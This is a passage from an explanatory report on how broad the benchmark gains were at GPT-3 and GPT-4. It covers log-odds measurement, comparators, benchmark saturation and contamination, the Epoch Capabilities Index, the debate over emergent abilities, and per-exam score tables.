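# How Broad Were the Benchmark Gains at Landmark AI Releases, from GPT-3 to the Reasoning Models?

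## How the size and breadth of a benchmark jump are measured

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can use this ability to answer questions, write code or summarise a document. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and compare them on benchmarks. A benchmark, also called an evaluation, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 198 science questions to answer or 500 bugs in real software to fix. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

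Most new models score higher than older ones on some benchmark, but at a few releases scores rose on a great many benchmarks at once: OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, its GPT-4 in 2023, and the reasoning models that followed from late 2024. Developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning), to write out their working at length before answering. On how many benchmarks did each of these releases raise scores, and by how much? Did scores rise on nearly all benchmarks, or mainly on those for mathematics and coding?

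The breadth of past gains helps indicate how likely another sudden, broad advance is. If one change, such as a larger model or a new training method, raises scores on many benchmarks at once, it is a common shock, and the next one could affect law, medicine and software together, with no early warning from one field to the others. A concentrated gain, which comes mostly from one or two subject areas, might reflect training on problems whose answers a computer can check. It gives much less reason to expect gains in other areas.

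### Why percentage points mislead

Subtracting the old score from the new one gives the size of a gain in points, but it doesn't account for how much room was left to improve. A rise from 50% to 73% is 23 points, which is 46% of the possible improvement. A rise from 90% to 96% is only six points, but it is 60% of the possible improvement.

Log-odds put a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% on the same scale. If p is the share of tasks solved, the odds of success are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0; at 73% they are 2.7 and 0.99. At 90% the odds are 9 and the log-odds are 2.20; at 96% they are 24 and 3.18. Both rises are therefore about one unit, as is a rise from 2% to 5%, even though that is only three percentage points.

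Measuring gains in log-odds is a convention. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that going from 50% to 73% multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor as going from 73% to 88%, but that nobody has shown these to be equal gains in mathematical ability. The same caveat applies to every number below.

Log-odds also become unreliable near the maximum score, which the best models approach quickly. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and collects results, estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses an index of how tightly the top five models' scores cluster relative to the noise in those scores, and reports high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 text benchmarks. The index detects clustering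 at any score level, so on some of the 29 the leading models may all have scored well below the maximum. Those benchmarks can start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives.

Log-odds magnify small gains near a benchmark's ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 hard science questions, a model that goes from 99 right answers to 101 gains 0.04 log-odds, while one that goes from 194 to 196 gains 0.70. Those last few questions may also be faulty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for missing information, wrong answer keys and tests that reject good solutions. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. It flagged only five questions on GPQA Diamond, but that is enough to put any score above 193 in doubt.

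In the toy model from the post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a model's general capability can be estimated to within about 0.75 points on a common scale if it scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only to within about 4 points if it scores 95%.

Guessing also distorts log-odds gains near the bottom of the scale. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, so a rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 0.44 log-odds on the raw scores but 1.25 after correcting for guessing. The log-odds gains given for each release still use raw scores, because the true floor and ceiling of most benchmarks are not known well enough to correct for.

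### Three comparators

A comparator is the score that the new score is measured against, which can be that of the maker's previous model, the best earlier score by anyone, or the score expected from the existing trend. The table shows a hypothetical release. Each cell contains the comparator's score, with the new model's log-odds gain over it in brackets.

| Benchmark | New model | Maker's previous model | Best earlier score by anyone | Trend prediction |
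|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 70% | 30% (+1.69) | 45% (+1.05) | 50% (+0.85) |
| Coding | 65% | 35% (+1.24) | 50% (+0.62) | 58% (+0.30) |
| Science questions | 75% | 55% (+0.90) | 68% (+0.34) | 72% (+0.15) |
| Law questions | 80% | 65% (+0.77) | 77% (+0.18) | 80% (0.00) |
| General knowledge | 85% | 75% (+0.64) | 84% (+0.08) | 86% (−0.08) |
| Reading comprehension | 88% | 80% (+0.61) | 87% (+0.09) | 88% (0.00) |
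| Gains of 0.5 or more | | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The breadth of this advance depends on which of three valid comparisons is used. It is a sweeping advance over the maker's own previous model. It is an advance over the best previous results from any developer in mathematics and coding, with little change elsewhere. Only the gain in mathematics stands out from the trend.

The maker's previous model is the easiest comparator to find, since release announcements usually include its scores, but using it makes gains look larger for companies that were behind or waited a long time between releases. Lewis describes a related problem with rankings. A developer that holds back one very strong model moves the top of the table by a single place, while the same progress spread over a hundred small releases looks like a burst of activity. Comparing with the previous model has the opposite bias, because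 a longer wait produces a bigger jump.

Comparing a release with the frontier, the best earlier score by anyone, better shows what had newly become possible. A trend prediction is the most demanding comparator and the right one for judging whether a release was a surprise. It is also the hardest to obtain, because it requires a series of dated scores on the same benchmark and a choice of what shape of curve to fit to them. A benchmark that saturates within three years provides few such scores.

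### Breadth, and what counts as a broad jump

Breadth is the share of comparable benchmarks that rose by at least a stated amount at a release, together with the number of subject areas they cover. Without a minimum, the release in the invented example would count as improving on all six tests, because every score beat the previous best, even though four barely rose.

From here on, a "broad jump" means a release at which at least two thirds of comparable benchmarks, including most of those outside mathematics and coding, gain 0.5 log-odds or more over a stated comparator. These thresholds were chosen for this report and are not standard in the field. A gain of 0.5 log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65, which raises a score from 10% to 15%, from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 94%.

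The threshold for counting a score difference as progress is partly arbitrary, but it has to be larger than ordinary noise. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one open model's average on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and sampling settings, a spread that was not statistically significant on so few questions. That spread is 0.34 in log-odds, so it would have counted as progress under a threshold of 0.3.

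The summary for each release gives the number of benchmarks with a usable comparator, the share that rose, and the median gain in points and in log-odds. It also gives these figures separately for mathematics and coding and for everything else. For the invented release, all six benchmarks rose relative to the maker's previous model, with a median gain of 17.5 points (0.83 log-odds). The median gain was 35 points (1.47 log-odds) for mathematics and coding and 12.5 points (0.70 log-odds) for everything else. Measured against the best earlier score, the median gain for everything else falls to 2 points (0.13 log-odds).

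The split is there because a plain count of the available benchmarks would mostly measure mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists the shortage of suitable benchmarks outside programming and mathematics as a limitation of its analysis, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Faulty tasks can also hide real progress outside mathematics and coding. The audit by Wang and colleagues flagged major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but in 38.4% of professional tasks and 41.5% of medical ones. Suppose a fifth of the tasks on a medical benchmark are impossible to pass. A rise in the raw score from 60% to 70% is then 0.44 log-odds, which is below the threshold. On the tasks that can be passed, the same rise is from 75% to 87.5%, or 0.85 log-odds. The fault rates are rough. On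 three benchmarks whose faults people had already listed, only 41% to 58% of the audit agent's findings strictly matched a listed fault, although at least one of the lists was incomplete.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks wear out, no single one runs from GPT-3 to the present. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

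predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise as C passes D. When C equals D, the formula gives a score of 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* offers a convenient pair of cases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Take a model with a capability of 150:

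- C − D is 4.6 for both benchmarks.
- On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, and the predicted score is 59%.
- On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, and the predicted score is 72%.

To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A benchmark's slope also affects whether its gain counts towards breadth. Rearranged, the formula gives a benchmark's log-odds as a(C − D), so the log-odds gain at a release is the slope times the rise in capability. A five-point rise adds 0.40 on WeirdML and 1.05 on ARC-AGI, so the same general improvement passes the 0.5 threshold on ARC-AGI but not on WeirdML, even without any specialisation. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times those of older ones, and that they lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If so, a perfectly even advance would look somewhat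 concentrated in those subjects.

C, D and a are not known in advance, so Epoch estimates them from a large table of models' benchmark scores. Most of the cells are empty. Ho and colleagues, for example, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a model tested only on the harder one can still be placed on the common scale. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used least squares, the standard way of minimising such errors. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model as well as a central estimate.

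The scale has no natural unit or zero. Adding ten to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Because these values are arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 is not "15% better" than one with an ECI of 130. In the units that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

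Epoch AI and Lewis disagree about whether equal distances mean equal progress. Epoch AI holds that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the distances come from the S-shaped curve in the formula, and that other curves fit the data about as well. He seems right, but he also found that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so a different curve would change the size of particular gaps more than the overall picture.

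The estimates for early models are less precise than those for later ones. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put GPT-4 at 125.8, with a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 at 118.6, with an interval from 104.3 to 122.2. The interval is 32 points wide for InstructGPT, a 2022 descendant of GPT-3, but only five points wide for o3, a 2025 reasoning model. The series begins in December 2021, so it has no estimate for GPT-3 itself.

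A model's ECI estimate can also change when the model hasn't, because every new score enters a joint fit. Epoch's data put o3 at 144.25 in one version and 146.76 in a later one. Two ECI values being compared should therefore come from the same fit.

The most important limit of a single number here is that it cannot show breadth. A model can reach 150 by doing a little better on everything or much better on a few hard tests. The gaps between predicted and actual scores provide some of the missing information. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Why one number predicts so many scores so well is part of the question of why scores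 rise together.

### Three distortions

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports from large developers. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even the leading developers share no common set of benchmarks and tend to publish those that favor their own model. It adds that when a score is missing, the developer may never have run the test or may have run it and not published the result. This is a serious problem for a breadth count, because omitting a flat result shrinks the denominator and raises the share of benchmarks that improved.

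Companies seem mostly honest about the scores they publish. When Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models, none of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the seven scores that came directly from a model's maker were higher than Epoch's, by at most 2.8 points. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per company, but it suggests that selective reporting is a bigger worry than fabricated scores.

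Test questions also leak into training data, because models learn from the public internet, where benchmarks are posted. A model that has seen the answers is no longer showing the skill the test was meant to measure. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI, which created the benchmark, gave it up in February 2026 partly for this reason. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score much above 84% would be suspicious. Leaks tend to raise the newer model's score more, since the answers have had longer to reach its training data. Keeping the questions secret should help, but Akhtar and colleagues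 saw no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They had only four private ones, which is too few to be conclusive.

The last distortion is that the models in a comparison may have been tested under different conditions. On tasks where a model acts step by step, its score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. At scores around 70%, 11 points is about half a log-odds unit, enough to clear the threshold for a broad jump without any change to the model. The computing setup can also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, engineers at Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks failed, mostly because their system shut a task down as soon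 as it exceeded its allotted computing resources.

For reasoning models, the computing budget is the larger part of this problem. Epoch's data include scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several settings on a mock version of an American mathematics competition. Without extended thinking, it scored 22%. With thinking budgets of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens (word fragments), it scored 47%, 53% and 58%. The gain from the lowest score to the highest is 1.6 log-odds for the same model, which is larger than most gains between successive models in the invented table above.

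## GPT-3 (2020): many tasks without task-specific training

Before 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each benchmark. Each time, they took a general model and trained it further on thousands of solved examples of the task.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without task-specific training. In few-shot testing, they put a few solved examples into the prompt, added a new question, and let the model continue the text. For an arithmetic test, the prompt held 50 sums with answers and then one without. The examples don't change the model itself, so the same model can be used for every test. The researchers also tried one example (one-shot) and none (zero-shot).

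The examples often helped a great deal. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14% with no examples, 25% with one and 42% with 64. The examples also helped larger models more. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, few-shot prompting lowered the smallest model's score from 43% to 22% but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%.

GPT-3 was close in design to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, each on the same 300 billion tokens of text, which makes the paper close to a controlled experiment on size. Later models score far higher, but few releases since have come with such a complete record.

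### Compared with a model the size of GPT-2

The smaller version of GPT-3 closest in size to GPT-2 has 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The paper's appendix gives few-shot scores for this version and the full GPT-3 on 51 tests, and the full model scored higher on all of them. With no examples in the prompt, the full model scored higher on 49. The exceptions were BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where it scored two points lower, and WiC, a test of word meanings, where both models scored zero.

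The table covers 45 of the 51 tests. The other six are translation tasks, whose scores don't convert to log-odds. Four of the 45 use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the count treats F1 as if it were the share of right answers. The last column shows how often GPT-3 beat the best earlier result by any system.

| Kind of test | Gained 0.5 log-odds or more over the 1.3-billion model | Beat the best earlier result |
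|---|---|---|
| Completing passages and stories | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Factual questions from memory | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Everyday physics and school science | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Reading comprehension | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language-understanding tests) | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| ANLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
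| Arithmetic | 10 of 10 | no earlier result |
| Unscrambling words, and analogies | 6 of 6 | no earlier result |
| All | 34 of 45 | 3 of 29 |

The median gain over the smaller model was 14.8 points, or 1.01 log-odds. Outside arithmetic, 24 of 35 tests cleared the threshold, with a median gain of 12.5 points (0.81 log-odds). In arithmetic, the median gain was 26.6 points, but it has no finite value in log-odds because the smaller model scored zero on four of the ten tests and the full model scored 100% on another. The paper reports no coding benchmark.

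On these figures, GPT-3 only narrowly qualifies as a broad jump. Brown and colleagues devised the arithmetic and unscrambling tests, and all 15 cleared the threshold. Without them, the count is 19 of 30, or 63%, just short of two thirds. But four of the 11 misses fell short by less than 0.03 log-odds. One of the passes means very little, because the number of reversed words the model could correct rose only from 17 to 44 in 10,000.

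The smaller model is also slightly stronger than GPT-2, which it stands in for here, so this count probably understates the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 a little. With no examples, the smaller model scored 65 on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, compared with 55 for GPT-2 and 81.5 for the full GPT-3.

### Compared with the best specialised systems

GPT-3 looks much less impressive when compared with the best results of the day. It beat the earlier best result on only three of the 29 tests that had one, and its median result was 14.6 points below the record. Only one of the three gains, on LAMBADA, was as large as 0.5 log-odds.

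GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, which had no training set for fine-tuning. The previous record of 68% belonged to Turing-NLG, another general language model, with 17 billion parameters.

GPT-3's result on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is more striking in one way, because the previous record-holder had been fine-tuned and could search 21 million documents. That system scored 68.0%. GPT-3, answering from memory, scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. It still lost on the other two sets of factual questions, by 4 and 15 points. Its third win was on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, by 82.8% to 79.4%.

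The losses were often heavy:

- On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 against a record of 89.0. It came within three points on two of the eight tests, but on WiC it scored 49.4%, no better than tossing a coin.
- On the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing gets about 33%, it scored 37%, 34% and 40%. The records were 74%, 51% and 48%.
- In reading comprehension it came within six points of the record on CoQA. On DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic about a passage, it scored 36.5 against 89.1, and on the high-school version of RACE, a set of English exams, 47% against 90%.

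Brown and colleagues noticed that many of GPT-3's weak results came from tasks that involve comparing two sentences or snippets. Its translation results varied with the direction. GPT-3 beat the best supervised results the team could find for French and German into English, though the team doubted that those were the true records. When translating out of English, it lost by more than 11 points on the usual 100-point scale for every language. About 93% of the words in its training data were English.

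This was a harsh comparison for a model that had been given so few examples. BERT-Large, a well-known older model, was fine-tuned on 125,000 examples for SuperGLUE, while GPT-3 was given 32 per task. GPT-3 had the higher average score but beat BERT-Large on only four of the eight tests. The advance in 2020 was therefore that one model could do passably on dozens of tasks. Anyone who needed the best performance on a particular task would usually still have picked a specialised system.

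### How much had leaked

OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead estimated the effect on its scores. They flagged any test question that shared a long run of words, usually 13, with the training text, then scored the model on the remaining "clean" questions.

OpenAI flagged more than half the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks as overlapping with the training data. In most cases, the score on the clean questions was almost the same as the full score. On three of the reading tests, OpenAI flagged over 90% of the questions, but in every case it inspected, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions and answers. LAMBADA had substantial genuine leakage, yet its clean score was within half a point of the full one. For arithmetic, OpenAI searched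 the training data for the problems themselves and found 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions and two of 2,000 subtractions.

GPT-3's score fell by about three points on the clean parts of both PIQA and Winograd (one of the two pronoun tests), and the training data contained 132 of Winograd's 273 puzzles. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar fall on PIQA, which suggests that the clean questions may be harder. Still, GPT-3 scored 79.3% on the clean PIQA questions, about the same as the old record of 79.4%, so the PIQA win is doubtful. Without these two tests, the count against the smaller model is 33 of 43, and the count against the records is two of 27.

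Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss the effect of memorisation if the clean questions happen to be easier than the rest. They thought this was unlikely to have happened across so many tests, and small models, which can memorise less, showed similar shifts.

### A smooth curve, except in arithmetic

Brown and colleagues found that the average score across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. On SuperGLUE, a typical example, the average scores from the smallest model to the largest were 50, 56, 57, 60, 64, 64, 67 and 73. GPT-3's error in predicting the next word also stayed very close to the curve that earlier, smaller models had followed.

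On most tasks, the largest GPT-3 model continued the trend of the smaller ones. The last step can look like a sudden jump because it multiplied the model's size by 13.5, from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion, while the earlier steps were factors of between 1.7 and 2.8. A fairer comparison is with the tenfold increase from 1.3 billion to 13 billion. On 25 of the 35 tests outside arithmetic, the larger last step added less in log-odds than that tenfold increase had. Most of the exceptions were sentence-comparison tests on which the smaller models had been close to guessing.

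Arithmetic was different. These are the few-shot scores on four of the tests:

| Model size (parameters) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Three-digit subtraction | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 94.2% | 29.2% |

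The jump in arithmetic at the last step looks smaller in log-odds, but it doesn't disappear. Three-digit addition gained 2.8 over the tenfold step in model size and 3.8 over the last one. On all five arithmetic tests where both gains are finite, the last step added more, even after allowing for its size. The jump was partly foreseeable, since the 13-billion-parameter model already got more than half of the two-digit additions right.

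### Did the scoring rule create the jump?

Researchers came to call such cases emergent abilities, meaning that large models can do a task that small ones can't, and the change is hard to predict from the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness comes mainly from how researchers score the answers.

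Arithmetic tests give credit only when every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 6% to 24% to 66%, which looks like a sharp acceleration. But the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.0 to 1.2 to 0.4.

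Schaeffer and colleagues tie p to model size with a simple formula, where N is the number of parameters, c is positive and α is negative:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

accuracy on an answer of L tokens ≈ p(N)^L

They tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct each one, the sharp rise became gradual. When they went back to all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, the small models did better than chance. Their scores had looked like zero partly because the tests had too few questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

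The formula fits GPT-3's published scores only loosely. If each digit were equally likely to be right, every extra digit would cut the score by the same proportion. But going from two-digit to three-digit addition cut GPT-3's score by a fifth, and going from three to four digits cut it by two thirds. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the digits aren't independent.

Critics have questioned partial credit for arithmetic because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) doubts that counting the corrections an answer needs is a good measure of arithmetic skill. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) had already found three BIG-Bench tasks on which improvement stayed abrupt under every available scoring rule, including those that gave partial credit.

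Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, raise a more technical objection. Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth measures include the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly without any improvement in skill. Du and colleagues find that some abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold, and that continuous scoring doesn't remove this threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

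The scoring argument seems to explain much of the shape of GPT-3's arithmetic curve. The gain is no smaller for someone who needs correct answers, since one model got 8% of three-digit sums right and the next got 80%. But the argument suggests that researchers may be able to anticipate such gains if they look at partly correct answers and use enough questions.

### Weakest where the questions needed calculation

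MMLU, a test of 57 school, university and professional subjects, appeared a few months after GPT-3. It is a useful check because OpenAI could not have picked it to make the model look good. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave the test's four-option questions to several sizes of GPT-3 and to UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter system fine-tuned on other question-answering tests.

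| Subject group | GPT-3, 13 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Log-odds gain | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 27.1% | 40.8% | 0.62 | 45.6% |
| Social science | 25.6% | 50.4% | 1.08 | 56.6% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 24.3% | 36.7% | 0.59 | 40.2% |
| Other, including medicine and business | 26.5% | 48.8% | 0.97 | 54.6% |
| All | 26.0% | 43.9% | 0.80 | 48.9% |

On MMLU too, GPT-3 scored higher than a smaller version of itself in every category, but lower than UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned system. The smaller versions all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3's apparent sudden jump may partly reflect the scoring rule, because MMLU counts only the option that the model rates most likely, and this is one of the two rules behind most of the claimed emergent abilities. UnifiedQA also has far fewer parameters than GPT-3, so a model didn't need GPT-3's size to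 do better than guessing.

GPT-3 was weakest at calculation. Its scores ran from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It scored 47% in college medicine but only 30% in elementary mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could state the order of operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It also did poorly in law and moral judgement, which is why its humanities average isn't far above its science average.

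GPT-3 gained most on arithmetic, but those gains did not carry over to exam mathematics. The arithmetic tests consisted of short calculations in a fixed format, presented after 50 worked examples. An exam question might need several steps, which the model had to identify.

The next large models did little to change this. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, which beat GPT-3 on 55 of the 57 subjects. The two exceptions were abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. DeepMind's Chinchilla, the subject of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), raised the average again, from 60.0% to 67.6%, but did worse than Gopher on four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on a later model from Meta, lists the three models' scores side by side:

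| Subject | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 45.0% | 70.8% | 79.9% |
| Clinical knowledge | 48.0% | 67.2% | 75.1% |
| Astronomy | 49.0% | 65.8% | 73.0% |
| Elementary mathematics | 30.0% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| College mathematics | 34.5% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| Abstract algebra | 30.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% |

Some of these subjects have only about 100 questions, so differences of about five points mean little, but the gap between biology and college mathematics is far too large to be noise. Progress in this period was broad, with mathematics lagging behind. This is roughly the opposite of the concern that reasoning models improved mainly in mathematics and coding.

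### Extending the curves

In a 2020 post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden used the scores of all eight GPT-3 models to project how larger models would do. He rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero and the maximum as one, then plotted them against each model's loss, its error in predicting the next word. Scores on most benchmarks improved smoothly and at similar rates as the loss fell, but arithmetic was one of three exceptions.

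By August 2023 Finnveden had updated the graphs twice, first adding Google's PaLM and then PaLM-2 and GPT-4. His choice to compare models by loss has held up well. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but trained on much more text, and it scored higher on most MMLU subjects, so a projection based on parameters alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* later built on the same approach, estimating loss from parameter count and the amount of training data, and checking the curves against known results.

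Forecasters underestimated how quickly MMLU scores would rise. They expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

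## GPT-4 (2023): exams, knowledge tests and code

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on 34 exams and contests written for people and on seven standard benchmarks.

OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. There is no family of smaller models trained on the same text, and AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* notes that OpenAI didn't even disclose the model's size. The closest model for comparison is therefore GPT-3.5, which differed from GPT-4 in ways OpenAI has mostly not described.

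### Thirty-four exams

In the table, numbers in brackets are approximate percentiles among human test-takers. AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, are graded from 1 to 5. The last ten rows cover mathematics and coding.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | rose |
| LSAT, for law school | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) | rose |
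| SAT reading and writing (of 800) | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) | rose |
| GRE verbal (of 170) | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) | rose |
| GRE writing (of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | same |
| Biology olympiad semifinal (of 150) | 43 | 87 | rose |
| Chemistry olympiad, local round (of 60) | 24 | 36 | rose |
| Medical self-assessment | 53% | 75% | rose |
| Sommelier theory, introductory | 80% | 92% | rose |
| Sommelier theory, certified | 58% | 86% | rose |
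| Sommelier theory, advanced | 46% | 77% | rose |
| AP Art History | 5 | 5 | same |
| AP Biology | 4 | 5 | rose |
| AP Chemistry | 2 | 4 | rose |
| AP English Language | 2 | 2 | same |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 | same |
| AP Environmental Science | 5 | 5 | same |
| AP Macroeconomics | 2 | 5 | rose |
| AP Microeconomics | 4 | 5 | rose |
| AP Physics 2 | 3 | 4 | rose |
| AP Psychology | 5 | 5 | same |
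| AP US Government | 4 | 5 | rose |
| AP US History | 4 | 5 | rose |
| AP World History | 4 | 4 | same |
| SAT mathematics (of 800) | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) | rose |
| GRE quantitative (of 170) | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) | rose |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 | 4 | rose |
| AP Statistics | 3 | 5 | rose |
| AMC 10 contest (of 150) | 36 | 30 | fell |
| AMC 12 contest (of 150) | 30 | 60 | rose |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | rose |
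| LeetCode, easy (of 41) | 12 | 31 | rose |
| LeetCode, medium (of 80) | 8 | 21 | rose |
| LeetCode, hard (of 45) | 0 | 3 | rose |

Of the 34 scores, 26 rose, seven stayed the same and one fell. Nine of the 10 mathematics and coding scores rose, as did 17 of the 24 others. Three of the seven unchanged scores were on AP exams where GPT-3.5 already had the top grade.

Writing was the main exception. Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* reported in launch week that GPT-4 had not improved on either AP English exam or the GRE essay. Its grade of 2 in AP English Literature put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. This is an odd weakness in a language model, and a count of multiple-choice benchmarks would not have shown it.

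The fall on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, means very little. The contest has 25 questions worth six points each, so if the models answered every question, GPT-3.5 got six right and GPT-4 got five, about what guessing would produce. The rise on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, is also less significant than it seems, because both ratings are below those of 95% of human competitors.

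Some of GPT-4's gains came from its ability to read images, which GPT-3.5 lacked. OpenAI also reported GPT-4's results without images. Its GRE quantitative score dropped from 163 (80th percentile) to 157 (62nd), and it no longer beat GPT-3.5 in AP Microeconomics or AP US History. Without images, 24 of GPT-4's scores were still higher than GPT-3.5's, ten were the same and none were lower.

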